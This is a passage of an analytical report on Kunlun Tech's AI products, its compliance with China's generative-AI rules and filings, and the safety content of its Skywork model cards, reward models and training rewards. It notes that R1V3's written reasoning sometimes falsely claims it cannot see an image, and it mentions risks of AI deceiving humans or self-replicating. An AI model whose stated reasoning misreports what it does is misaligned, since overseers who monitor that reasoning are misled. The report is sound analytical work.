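# Kunlun Tech's approach to AI safety and its compliance with China's generative AI rules

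## Kunlun's AI business and the Chinese rules that apply to it

Kunlun Tech (昆仑万维) is a Beijing internet company that develops the Skywork family of AI models. It began in 2008 with web games, and its shares have traded on ChiNext, the Shenzhen exchange's board for growth companies, since January 2015. It also bought stakes in the browser maker Opera and the dating app Grindr. It started work on generative AI in 2022, according to Kunlun Tech's *About Us*. Kunlun uses the name Skywork for its open releases and its products abroad, and Tiangong (天工) for its Chinese service.

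Kunlun's AI products include much more than a chatbot. *昆仑万维2026上半年营收同比增长43.55%至53.59亿，全栈AI战略进入商业兑现期* (2026), an article on the half-year results that the business outlet Yicai (第一财经) tags as advertising, lists the video model SkyReels, the music model Mureka, an office agent that carries out tasks for its user, and Matrix-Game, which generates explorable game worlds in real time. Kunlun also runs two short-drama apps for audiences abroad, DramaWave (paid) and FreeReels (free). AI generated more than 90% of the new dramas that DramaWave released in July 2026. Kunlun's companion app, Linky, lets people chat with invented characters, some created by other users.

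Almost all of Kunlun's revenue comes from outside China. 每经网's *昆仑万维三季报出炉* (2026) reports revenue of 8.94 billion yuan for the first three quarters of 2026, up 54% on a year earlier, with 8.71 billion (97%) from overseas. What Kunlun calls its Tiangong AI business brought in 4.32 billion yuan, up 168%. At least 94% of that AI income came from abroad, because Kunlun's entire domestic revenue was about 230 million yuan. Revenue is a poor guide to the number of Chinese users, though, since a free chatbot can have many users and earn almost nothing.

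There is also a Singapore company, Skywork AI Pte. Ltd. *Skywork*, an entry in labindex, an unofficial directory of AI laboratories, dates the company's incorporation to July 2021 and traces it to a merger of Kunlun's subsidiary Star Group with a start-up, Singularity AI. The entry lists Kunlun's founder, Zhou Yahui, as one of two chief executives. It is weaker evidence than a company filing and does not show which entity operates which product.

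### Who the Interim Measures cover

Chinese regulators give more weight to where a service's users are than to where its developer is. The central rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), the country's internet regulator, issued it with six other government bodies in July 2023, and it took effect on 15 August.

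Article 2 applies the Interim Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. So Kunlun can train a model in Beijing without coming under the Interim Measures, and on a plain reading, they also don't cover an app that serves only users abroad.

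It is less clear which services count as public. In August 2023, 解 and 赵 (2023), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, warned in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that these may include a test version with enough users, a product that business customers make available to the public, and an app that only wraps someone else's model. The Interim Measures would also apply to Skywork AI in Singapore if it offered a service to mainland users. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against a service from abroad that breaks the rules. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), in *平衡与发展*, took this to include blocking access to the service's websites and apps.

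Article 2 of the Interim Measures says that where the state has separate rules on news publishing, film and television production, or literary and artistic creation, those rules prevail. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) treats such activities as exempt altogether, which is broader than the wording supports. AI short drama made for Chinese viewers would therefore raise the question of whether separate rules apply, which a chatbot would not. The Interim Measures do not mention open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone can download and run. Kunlun publishes some of its models this way, under its own licence conditions. Article 22 defines the provider as whoever uses the technology to provide the service, so a company that built a public Chinese chatbot on Skywork weights would have the provider's duties itself.

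### What the rules ban

Article 4 first requires services to uphold "socialist core values" and bars them from generating material that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the country's image or promotes separatism. The same clause bans content that promotes terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred, as well as violent or pornographic content and "false and harmful information".

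Some of the article's other requirements are softer. Providers must take "effective measures" to prevent discrimination (by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, health and so on) and to improve transparency and accuracy, but they don't have to guarantee the results. They must also respect intellectual property and other people's privacy, reputation, and physical and mental health. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal output must stop generating it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report to the authorities. Regulators dropped a three-month limit for that retraining that had appeared in an earlier draft.

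### Security assessment, two filings and a registration

Article 17 of the Interim Measures imposes heavier duties, a security assessment and an algorithm filing, on generative services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The Measures do not define this phrase. 解 and 赵 borrow a definition from a 2018 regulation, which lists forums, chat rooms, short video, live streaming and mini-programs. They advise a broad reading, under which a service may well qualify if it is open to unspecified users or has comment and posting functions. A general chatbot such as Tiangong, which Kunlun has filed, easily meets that description.

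Algorithm filing, the older procedure, comes from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The 2023 rules on synthetic content extended it to generative services and the companies that supply their technology. Within ten working days of launching a service, the provider registers itself and then its algorithm on the CAC's online register, attaching a self-assessment and a description for publication. The regulator has thirty working days to decide, but in 2023 the process usually took two or three months because applicants often had to supply missing documents.

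Model filing covers the generative service as a whole. The term does not appear in the Interim Measures, but officials treat Article 17 as the basis for the filing. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide on the Guangzhou city government's website, sets out the steps. A company prepares a security assessment report, its user agreement and privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also provides test accounts, some with its moderation layer on and some with it off. The provincial internet office checks the documents and tests the model, then the CAC does both again and issues a filing number. Kunlun would apply to Beijing's office, whose procedure may differ in detail.

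Registration is for an application that calls a model someone else has already filed. It requires no security assessment report, and the applicant receives a "launch number". A start-up that built a Chinese app on Tiangong's interface would register the app, whereas Kunlun has to file the model. One product can need both algorithm filing and model filing, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. An entry in the algorithm register therefore does not show that a company has completed model filing.

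### The numbers behind the assessment

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document usually cited as TC260-003. It sets the pass mark that the Interim Measures lack. Providers assess themselves against it, or hire someone to do so, and submit the report when they file. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025 and has been in force since 1 November 2025. Kunlun is not among the drafting organisations of either text, though Baidu, Alibaba's cloud arm and MiniMax worked on both.

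Both texts set out the same 31 risks for judging answers. The risks cover core values and banned political content (eight), discrimination (nine), commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement (five), the rights of individuals (seven), and the accuracy and usefulness of answers in sensitive fields such as medicine (two). The thresholds did not change between 2024 and 2025.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Threshold | Failures allowed in that sample |
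|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% | 100 unsafe answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused | 15 refused |

The last row is there because a model could pass the other tests by refusing everything. The questions for this test must cover China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a chatbot that refuses all questions about Chinese politics should fail.

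Under the 90% threshold, a model can give up to 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions drawn from the provider's bank and still pass. The questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so a 10% failure rate on the test does not mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong. The threshold also applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering. A model whose true rate of good answers is 89% would still pass by chance on about one draw in six.

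A bigger weakness is that neither text sets a pass mark for each risk. The bank needs only 50 questions on a risk such as the promotion of terrorism. In a bank of 2,000, a draw of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and the model could fail every one and still pass with 75 more failures allowed. The refusal test would not reliably catch such a model either. It needs only 20 questions per risk in a bank of 500, so a draw of 300 would contain about 12, and the model is allowed 15 failures. Regulators may well catch the model in the tests they run during model filing.

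A provider must reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The remaining data must then be at least 96% clean in a manual check of at least 4,000 items, and at least 98% clean in an automated check of at least a tenth of the data.

It is uncertain how strictly the standard is enforced. Its GB/T designation means it is recommended, not mandatory, and the refusal thresholds are in an appendix "for reference", though the 90% rule is in the main text. Georgetown University's CSET, which published the English translation, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter provisions are in such a competitive industry. Still, the standard's introduction links it to filing and registration, so a company that needs a filing number has good reason to meet it.

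### Labels and companions

Later rules apply more directly to songs, videos and invented characters. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to give AI-generated content a visible or audible label and a second label in the file's metadata. The metadata must include the provider's name or code and a content number, as 解 and colleagues explain. App stores and other platforms must check an app for these labelling functions before they list it. A mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the format (国家市场监督管理总局、国家标准化管理委员会, *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法*, 2025). Kunlun would therefore have to label Mureka's songs and SkyReels' clips wherever it offers them to the Chinese public.

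Newer rules on human-like companion services were issued by the CAC and four other departments on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. In the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026)), Article 2 covers services to the mainland public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The rules don't cover customer service bots, question-answering tools or work assistants, so they don't apply to Kunlun's office agents.

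A provider must submit a security assessment to the provincial internet office when it launches a companion service or changes it substantially, and when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It must remind people that they are talking to an AI, and it may not aim to make users dependent on the service or to replace human contact. It must check users' ages and may not offer minors a virtual partner or other intimate relationship. If a user says they intend to commit suicide or harm themselves, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

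Linky is the kind of product these rules describe, but they apply to it only if Kunlun offers it in mainland China. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* concluded that the December 2025 draft did not cover products aimed at users overseas, and Article 2 of the final rules still covers only products offered to the public in mainland China.

### What is in force, and the penalties

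As of December 2026, the rules on recommendation algorithms (2022) and synthetic content (2023), the Interim Measures, the labelling rules, the companion rules and the ethics-review measures all apply. Ten departments issued the ethics-review measures on 2 April 2026, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026). These measures cover more of Kunlun's research and development than the Interim Measures do, because they apply to companies that carry out AI research and development in China, whether or not they offer a public service.

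The Interim Measures set no fine of their own. Article 21 refers to the penalties in existing statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those statutes don't cover a violation, the authorities can warn a provider, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the violation, and in serious cases they can suspend the service. Criminal liability is also possible. 贾 and 龙 (2025) observed in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that the December 2025 draft of the companion rules followed the same pattern and set no separate fine.

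Removal from the market is the more likely threat. Yin and colleagues expect the CAC to take down unfiled services, particularly those with many users or illegal output. They also report that the founder of the companion app Alien Chat is under criminal prosecution over pornographic content that its AI generated. A suspension inside China would affect less than 3% of Kunlun's revenue, but a prosecution would be more serious because the company has its headquarters in Beijing.

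### Content security and frontier risk

Nearly everything in these rules concerns content security, the prevention of output that is illegal, politically prohibited, discriminatory or otherwise banned. Frontier risk is the separate concern that a highly capable model might help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack, or might escape human control. The two overlap a little, since a request for bomb-making instructions could fall under terrorism, but a model can pass every test in the table without anyone having measured whether it can design a pathogen or copy itself to another server. Besides its content tests, TC260's 2024 document instructs providers to watch for AI that may deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It sets no tests or thresholds for these risks. GB/T 45654-2025 kept the content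 tests and has no equivalent passage, although it does require checks for backdoors and malicious inputs. The ethics-review measures come closer to addressing frontier risk. They require a second review by outside experts for highly autonomous decision systems in safety-sensitive settings, but a company can skip that step if its filing already included an ethics review.

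## Kunlun's filings and the content controls in its services

### From invited test to public service

Kunlun opened Tiangong to outside testers four months before the Interim Measures took effect. Tang (2023), in *Kunlun Tech’s Stock Surges After Chinese Internet Firm Invites Users to Test*, reported that users could register on a website for a test of Tiangong 3.5 on 17 April 2023. Singularity AI, the start-up that developed the model with Kunlun, owned the intellectual property at that point, and Kunlun was to receive half of the net profit. In a news item that June, Kunlun Tech (2023) also described the model as jointly developed. The filing could therefore be under the name of a company other than the listed parent.

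TechNode reported that Kunlun began a second test on 23 August 2023, when it opened Tiangong AI Search, a search engine that answers in conversation and links to its sources. Of Kunlun's steps, this one raises a compliance question, because the Interim Measures had been in force for eight days and the reported filing was still ten weeks away. 解 and 赵, the Han Kun lawyers who warned that a test with enough users might count as a public service, also noted how app stores were reacting to the rules. On 31 July a leading store had announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services because they lacked the necessary licences. TechNode did not report how many people tested Tiangong AI Search. If anyone could join, the duty to file probably applied already, but Kunlun has a reasonable case that it did not if the test was kept small.

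The evidence for the date of the model filing is weak. The only source found for it is a developer's blog post, Jishuzhan's *【中国开源生态再添一员】天工AI开源自家的Skywork*, which reports that Tiangong completed its filing and opened to the public on 3 November 2023. The post has no filing number and cites no official document.

Still, the date is plausible. Moonshot's *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026) gives the same day for the filing of Kimi, a rival chatbot from another Beijing company. Three days later, TMTPost's *Green Light Given to 11 AI Large Models in China* (2023) reported that a second batch of about 11 models had completed the procedure, bringing the national total to about 20. TMTPost named five of the companies, including NetEase and Ant Group, but did not mention Kunlun or Moonshot.

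The filing itself is better supported. CAICT, a Chinese government think tank, counted at least 56 companies that had deployed large models in government work, and listed Kunlun among the 15 with "registered" models. In the English translation, "registered" probably refers to model filing, as it does in TMTPost, rather than the lighter registration procedure. CAICT gives no filing number or date for Kunlun, but the CAC's list of filed services would show both.

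Tiangong has changed a lot since then. Cinda Securities (2024) reports that Kunlun released Tiangong 2.0 and a new version of the app on 6 February 2024. Kunlun opened Tiangong 3.0 and a music model, SkyMusic, for public testing on 17 April, according to Zhitong Finance's *Huajin Securities* (2024). In January 2025, it added two versions of Tiangong 4.0, one for reasoning and one for voice, to the website and app, according to the summary of its 2025 annual report (Kunlun Tech, 2026). It released its office agent in May.

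MWM, an unofficial app directory, now lists the Tiangong app as a general agent that searches the web, analyses documents, looks up share prices and generates images, video and music. It lists more than 2.5 million downloads. Providers can amend their filings, and the CAC recorded one amendment across all filed services in September and October 2026. It is unknown whether Kunlun has amended its 2023 filing, so that filing is poor evidence about the product people use today.

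### What Kunlun has disclosed about its filings

Moonshot's notice is a useful standard for comparison. It lists on one page the name, number, date and legal entity for both of Kimi's filings, with links to the official registers, and Moonshot promises to update the details when they change. A researcher needs the date as well as the number because the number can be misleading. Kimi's model filing number ends in 20231016, which looks like a date but is 18 days earlier than the filing date Moonshot gives.

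In the table, "not found" means that the detail does not appear in the text of the CAC's announcement of 20 November 2026, in Kunlun's annual report summary or in the other documents described above. For algorithm filings, it also means that a web search in December 2026 did not find the detail. It does not cover the CAC's full lists, which may contain entries for any of these products.

| Product | Legal entity | Type of filing | Number | Date |
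|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiangong | Not found (the app's publisher is Beijing Kunlun Tech Co., Ltd.) | Model filing | Not found | 3 November 2023, according to Jishuzhan |
| Tiangong | Not found | Algorithm filing | Not found | Not found |
| SkyMusic and Mureka (music) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| SkyReels (video) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Linky (companion chat) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
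| Kimi, for comparison | Beijing Moonshot Technology Co., Ltd. | Model filing | Beijing-MoonShot-20231016 | 3 November 2023 |
| Kimi, for comparison | Beijing Moonshot Technology Co., Ltd. | Algorithm filing | 110108896786101240023 | June 2024 |

The empty cells have different meanings. Tiangong is a public Chinese service, so it should have an algorithm filing as well as a model filing. SkyMusic probably needed one too if its 2024 test was open to the mainland public because, as 解 and colleagues explain, the rules on synthetic content apply to music generation as well as to text, speech, images and virtual characters. Mureka, SkyReels and Linky may have no Chinese filing because Kunlun does not offer them to the mainland public.

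A company that sells access to a model can also have to file, because algorithm filing extends to technology suppliers. Kunlun sells developers API access to SkyReels and Mureka. If a mainland company built a service on either one, Kunlun could need an algorithm filing as its supplier.

These entries are hard to find with a web search. The CAC publishes filed algorithms in large batches, and Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* records 487 in the August 2024 batch. An entry might also be listed under the name of a subsidiary or of an algorithm with no obvious link to the product.

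An easier way to check Tiangong is to look at its own app or website, which should display the filing number of the model it uses. Providers must show the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page, a duty that the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) repeats. MWM's listing does not show the number, but the duty does not apply to unofficial directories.

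Kunlun passes the same obligation on to users of its open weights. In the README for its open models, Skywork asks users not to run them as internet services "without appropriate security reviews and records". "Records" is probably a literal translation of the Chinese word for filing. Kunlun clearly knew about the requirement, but the request doesn't show whether it completed its own filings.

### Controls in the Chinese service

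A web search in December 2026 did not find Tiangong's user agreement or privacy policy, which would be the most direct evidence of what Kunlun forbids, how it checks users' identity, how people can complain and what it does to protect children. Kunlun's annual report summary covers models, products and revenue at length but does not mention content moderation, complaint channels, protection of minors or the filing. A summary for shareholders has little reason to cover these subjects, so their absence means little.

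The filing procedure gives some indirect evidence of Kunlun's content controls. If Beijing's officials already required a user agreement and a list of blocked keywords in 2023, Kunlun had at least a written policy and a keyword filter when it filed.

Guangzhou's guide lists four documents for an algorithm filing: a signed commitment, a statement of how the company carries out its responsibility for algorithm safety, a safety self-assessment, and a description for publication. Only the last is for the public, so users would learn little from even a complete set of filings about how the filter works or how often it fails.

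Other controls depend on what the app does. If Tiangong recommends content, the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require an option to turn off personalisation and a mode for minors that limits the type of content and time spent on it. The labelling rules apply to the images, songs and videos it generates. Beijing's authorities reminded providers to add these labels when they announced the city's latest filings, according to Beijing Daily's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

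These legal duties don't show what Tiangong does in practice. Someone could test the labels by generating a song in the app, looking for the visible or audible label and reading the file's metadata. Testing the filter would take more work because it would require both banned and harmless questions. None of the documents described above reports either test.

Kunlun's security claims concern its agents, not the content they produce. It states in the annual report summary that its browser agent, which clicks through websites on the user's behalf, works in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. Kunlun also promotes Skywork Desktop, its Windows agent, by saying it can read and process files without uploading them to the cloud. This would help with privacy, but it would not stop the agent from damaging a local file or producing illegal text. Kunlun gives no test results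 for either product in the summary.

It is unclear whether regulators have taken action against Kunlun. The annual report summary reports no event in 2025 with a major effect on the company's operations, so a long suspension of a major product that year is unlikely. But a warning, a small fine or a brief removal from an app store could easily be too minor to report, and the statement does not cover 2023, 2024 or 2026. Regulators' penalty notices and lists of removed apps would be better evidence.

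### What the filing proves

If the reported date is right, Tiangong was among the first 20 or so models to complete the procedure. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports 346 filings by the end of March 2025. By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, and another 955 applications had completed registration. Providers completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, more than six times as many as in the first two batches together.

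Beijing accounts for about a quarter of the filed services, with 325 by 28 October. It also had 352 registered applications by 19 November, according to Jiemian's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). A filing does not show that a company built its own model. Of the 201 models Beijing had on file in January, companies had made 109 by fine-tuning a model already on file and had developed the other 92 independently, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026).

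A filing has some value as evidence. It ties a service to a legal entity that the authorities can hold responsible. Under the procedure in Guangzhou's guide, provincial and national officials must also both have tested the model, which is more than TMTPost's description of a "registration system, instead of approvals" suggests. In late 2023, having a filing set Kunlun apart from most of its competitors. But the CAC counts only completed filings, not refusals or withdrawn applications, so its totals don't show how hard the assessment is to pass.

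Tiangong's reported filing came before TC260 published the final version of its tests in February 2024, so the filing is not evidence that Tiangong met the 90% threshold for safe answers or the two limits on refusals. Officials may have applied similar tests in 2023, and Kunlun may have run the later tests on newer versions of Tiangong, but the CAC's announcement contains no assessment results for any service.

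### Products outside the Interim Measures

The two drama apps are the clearest examples of Kunlun products outside the Interim Measures. Kunlun lists the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain and France among DramaWave's main markets, and reports fast growth for FreeReels in South-East Asia and Latin America. Opera's browsers and StarMaker, a karaoke and live-streaming community, are also overseas businesses. StarMaker offers AI covers, voice changing and AI-generated live-stream presenters. The rules on synthetic content would cover features like these in mainland China.

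Other products are harder to classify. Kunlun says Mureka and Skywork Desktop are for users worldwide, which could include mainland China. It also refers to an "overseas version" of its office agent, so the overseas and Chinese versions may have different controls. SkyProduction, a drama-making tool that Kunlun launched in March 2026, is open to professional teams and uses outside video models such as Seedance and Kling alongside SkyReels. If Kunlun offered the tool to the mainland public, it would have to consider the status of each outside model as well as its own.

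Users outside China depend on local law and each product's own terms for protection. Kunlun's annual report summary lists no banned uses, age limits or complaint procedures for any of these products, so it cannot be used to assess those terms. In the summary, Kunlun tells shareholders that better characters and models have led people to spend more time with Linky's AI characters and made them more willing to pay. China's companion rules forbid providers to make dependence a design goal. Longer use is not the same as dependence, but Kunlun would have to defend its pursuit of longer use to regulators if it offered Linky in mainland China.

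Kunlun is also testing a game, *猫森小镇*, set in a school town where players form social relationships with AI characters. The summary gives no release market. A mainland release would probably require at least registration if the characters ran on a filed model such as Tiangong, and the companion rules could also apply if the relationships involved continuing emotional interaction. The CAC counted one companion service among the 133 new model filings in September and October 2026, but the text of its announcement does not name the service.

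## What Kunlun's model cards and technical reports say about safety

Kunlun's open releases come with more public documentation than its filings, which each cover one service and leave most of the paperwork with the regulator. Developers that publish open weights usually include a model card, which describes the model's training, test results, uses and limits. They sometimes add a longer technical report. Skywork's page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, listed 81 models and 13 datasets in March 2026. Kunlun groups its main releases there under visual reasoning, image generation, mathematics and code, reward models, and video. It has no separate group for safety, although its reward model research includes some work on safety.

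### Skywork-13B and its training data

Skywork-13B dates from 2023 and is small and old by today's standards, so its documents mainly show Kunlun's early practice. Skywork claims on the base model's card that it removed low-quality and harmful text from the training data of 3.2 trillion tokens (word fragments). The Chinese text also lists "sensitive information" (敏感信息), which the English omits. The phrase could mean personal data, politically sensitive material or both.

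The technical report describes no such filter. In *Skywork: A More Open Bilingual Foundation Model*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) set out how they built SkyPile, the collection from which they drew the training data:

1. Structural extraction strips menus, contact details and other clutter from web pages.
2. Distribution filtering compares passages by meaning and drops those that recur very often.
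3. Deduplication, which the team treats as part of the previous step, removes repeated text.
4. Quality filtering discards pages that are in neither English nor Chinese, then uses a classifier to estimate whether each page would make a suitable Wikipedia reference. The team kept only the high-quality groups.

The last step would remove some harmful text by accident, since spam and pornography are rarely good Wikipedia references. But a clear, accurate page on making explosives might well pass, and so might a respectable newspaper article on a subject that Chinese regulators ban. For code, the team used simple rules such as line length, which don't check for harmful content.

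Wei and colleagues may have omitted a harmful-content filter from their report, or the model card may describe the quality filter in stronger words. The gap is harder to excuse because the report promises "a comprehensive disclosure" of the model's development. Neither document defines harmful text or gives the amount removed.

Kunlun published more than 150 billion tokens of SkyPile's web text, so outsiders could partly test the claim on the card by running the manual check from TC260's standard on a sample. A bad result would count against the claim, but a good one would prove less because Kunlun may have cleaned the public portion more thoroughly than the rest.

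In their limitations section, Wei and colleagues raise two points, both technical. They do not know whether two-stage training beats single-stage training, and they warn that a model's skill at predicting one kind of text may not carry over to other tasks. They do not discuss bias, false answers or misuse. Their tests cover exam questions, school mathematics, common sense and the prediction of recent Chinese articles.

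The report covers a base model, which only continues text. Developers normally teach a model to refuse harmful requests at a later stage, so refusal tests would belong with the conversational version, Skywork-13B-Chat. Wei and colleagues leave the details of that version to Kunlun's GitHub repository.

### The declaration and the licence

In a declaration on the card, Kunlun also tells people not to use Skywork for anything unlawful or anything that endangers national or social security, and not to put it into an internet service without a security review and filing (备案 in the Chinese text). Kunlun disclaims all liability for problems arising from the open model, including data security issues, "public opinion risks" and harm from people misleading or abusing the model.

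A start-up that built a public Chinese chatbot on Skywork-13B would have to file even without the declaration. In the declaration, Kunlun mentions this requirement and tries to avoid responsibility for the consequences, but it gives the start-up little help in complying. The model card reports no refusal rate and no results on risky questions, so the start-up would have to produce all of that evidence itself for its security assessment.

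It is unclear how far Kunlun could enforce the declaration. The Chinese verb in the sentence on filing (要求) is closer to "require" than to the English "request", but Kunlun then says it hopes users will comply. Any firmer power would have to come from the Skywork Community License, a separate document that Kunlun tells users to follow in the card. That power would depend on whether the licence repeats the ban and lets Kunlun end a user's rights for breaking it.

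The card allows commercial use without a further application, so Kunlun does not vet companies before they build on the model. It also cannot recall weights that someone has already downloaded. Even with a strict licence, Kunlun could usually act only after a violation, and only against a user it could identify.

### Later releases

The table covers the same items for three later reports. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describe reward models, which score answers. Developers use them to train another model or select its output. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (Shen, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reasons about images. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its failures. "Not found" means not found in the named documents in December 2026.

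| Release and documents | Harmful-content tests | Red teaming | Stated limits | Use restrictions | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-13B (card and report) | Not found | Not found | Training method, choice of test text, unforeseen problems with model or data | No unlawful use or threat to security; no internet service without review and filing | Skywork Community License |
| Skywork-Reward (report) | Ranking of safe and unsafe answers | Not found | Possible overfitting to the benchmark, overlap with test questions | Not found | Not found |
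| Skywork-R1V3 (report) | Not found | Not found | Hallucinated reasoning, data curation, video and agent skills | Not found | Not found |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (report) | Ranking of safe and unsafe answers | Not found | Conflicting human preferences, noisy labels, possible cultural bias | Not found; users advised to run their own safety tests | Not found for the models |

The missing licences and use restrictions mean little, because developers usually put these on the model card or in the code repository. The missing safety tests matter more, because developers normally publish them in a technical report, and Shen and colleagues included 16 other benchmarks in theirs.

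The table omits several releases, including Skywork-MoE, o1 Open, R1V4 and the SkyReels video models, so it provides no evidence about them. SkyReels deserves a separate check because one model on Skywork's page turns a voice recording into a talking face, which raises a risk of impersonation that none of the documents in the table addresses.

### How Kunlun rewarded R1V3

R1V3 shows most clearly what Kunlun was training for. Shen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. They scored each answer with this formula:

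R = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format

The accuracy score is 1 if either a set of rules or a second language model accepts the final answer, and 0 otherwise. The format score is 1 if the answer follows the required layout, which separates the reasoning from the conclusion. In total, a correct answer scores 1.0 in the right layout and 0.8 in the wrong one, while a wrong answer in the right layout scores 0.2.

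The training method then compares each score with the others for the same question. For example, if four answers all have the right layout but only two are correct, they score 1.0, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Each correct answer gets (1.0 − 0.6) / 0.4 = +1, which makes it more likely in future, and each wrong one gets −1. A correct answer that also insulted the user or explained how to hurt someone would still get +1, because the formula has no term for harmlessness.

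Under the same formula, a refusal to answer a dangerous chemistry question would score at most 0.2, while a correct answer would score 1.0. Such a question probably never came up in training, since the 15,000 questions at this stage were all school-level mathematics. The formula trained R1V3 neither to comply with harmful requests nor to refuse them.

Any tendency to refuse requests would have had to come from elsewhere, most likely InternVL-38B, the open model on which Kunlun built R1V3. Shen and colleagues trained R1V3 without a penalty, common in this method, that keeps a model close to its starting point. Any such tendency may still have survived the training, but they report no test that would show whether it did.

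R1V2, Kunlun's previous model, had a broader reward than R1V3. *Skywork R1V* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes rewarding the first model for accuracy and format at the reinforcement stage. *Skywork R1V2* (Chris, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds a score from Kunlun's reward model for images and text, which could have favoured harmless answers, depending on the data behind the reward model. R1V3's formula drops that score. Shen and colleagues used the same reward model earlier in R1V3's training, alongside GPT-4o, to remove rambling and overlong examples.

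### Reliability and misuse

The closest the R1V3 report comes to a safety result is its score on HallusionBench, which tests whether a model describes images correctly when an illusion or its own expectations might mislead it. R1V3 answered 61.3% of questions correctly, compared with 56.2% for GPT-4o and 58.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The benchmark measures reliability for users who want true answers, but not how the model responds to users who want something harmful, for whom a more reliable model may be more dangerous.

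Shen and colleagues report that on 47 of 900 test questions, R1V3 wrote in its reasoning that it could not see the image, although the rest of its reasoning showed that it understood the picture. Its accuracy was 51.1% on those questions and 77.3% on the others. Anyone who monitored R1V3's written reasoning for warning signs would therefore be reading text that is sometimes false.

Chris and colleagues noticed that too much reinforcement could make R1V2 hallucinate more about images, so they monitored the problem and adjusted the reward thresholds. Kunlun was clearly looking for side effects of its training, but the ones it reports concern accuracy.

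A misuse review might have caught a privacy risk in one example in the R1V3 report. The researchers gave the model a photograph of a city at night and asked where it was. R1V3 named Chongqing, gave a latitude and longitude, and explained the clues it had used. The report presents this as a demonstration of skill and does not mention privacy, although the same skill could help a stalker work out where someone took a photograph.

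### The safety data in Skywork-Reward

The best evidence that Kunlun has worked on harmful requests comes from its reward models. Liu and colleagues trained the 2024 versions on 81,973 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. Of these, 6,709 pairs (about 8%) came from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. The better answer was the refusal if the request was harmful, such as how to make a bomb, and the helpful answer if it was harmless, such as how to make a cake. Pairs with harmless requests keep the reward model from always favouring refusals.

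Because an early version of the reward model already handled plain requests well, the team limited those pairs to adversarial ones, which people or models had written to be deceptive. Adding all of these hurt the model's general judgement more than it helped its safety judgement, so the team kept only the pairs that the early version had already ranked correctly. Liu and colleagues report that safety scores still improved, with almost no general loss. But this rule removed the pairs the model was getting wrong, which were probably the most useful for training it on disguised requests.

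For each pair, training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(score of better answer − score of worse answer)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the refusal scores 2.0 and the bomb recipe 0.5, the difference is 1.5, σ is about 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the loss rises to about 1.70 and training makes a larger correction to the model. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both would leave it unchanged. No particular score therefore means "safe".

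### How well the reward models rank safe answers

The two reports give separate safety scores on three benchmarks. RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. RewardBench v2 and RMB are harder and test whether it can pick the best of several. The figures are percentages, and a dash means neither report gives a score.

| Kunlun reward model | RewardBench, safety | RewardBench v2, safety | RMB, harmlessness |
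|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, 8 billion parameters, first release | 90.6 | 93.3 | – |
| 2024, 8 billion, cleaned data | 92.7 | – | 56.8 |
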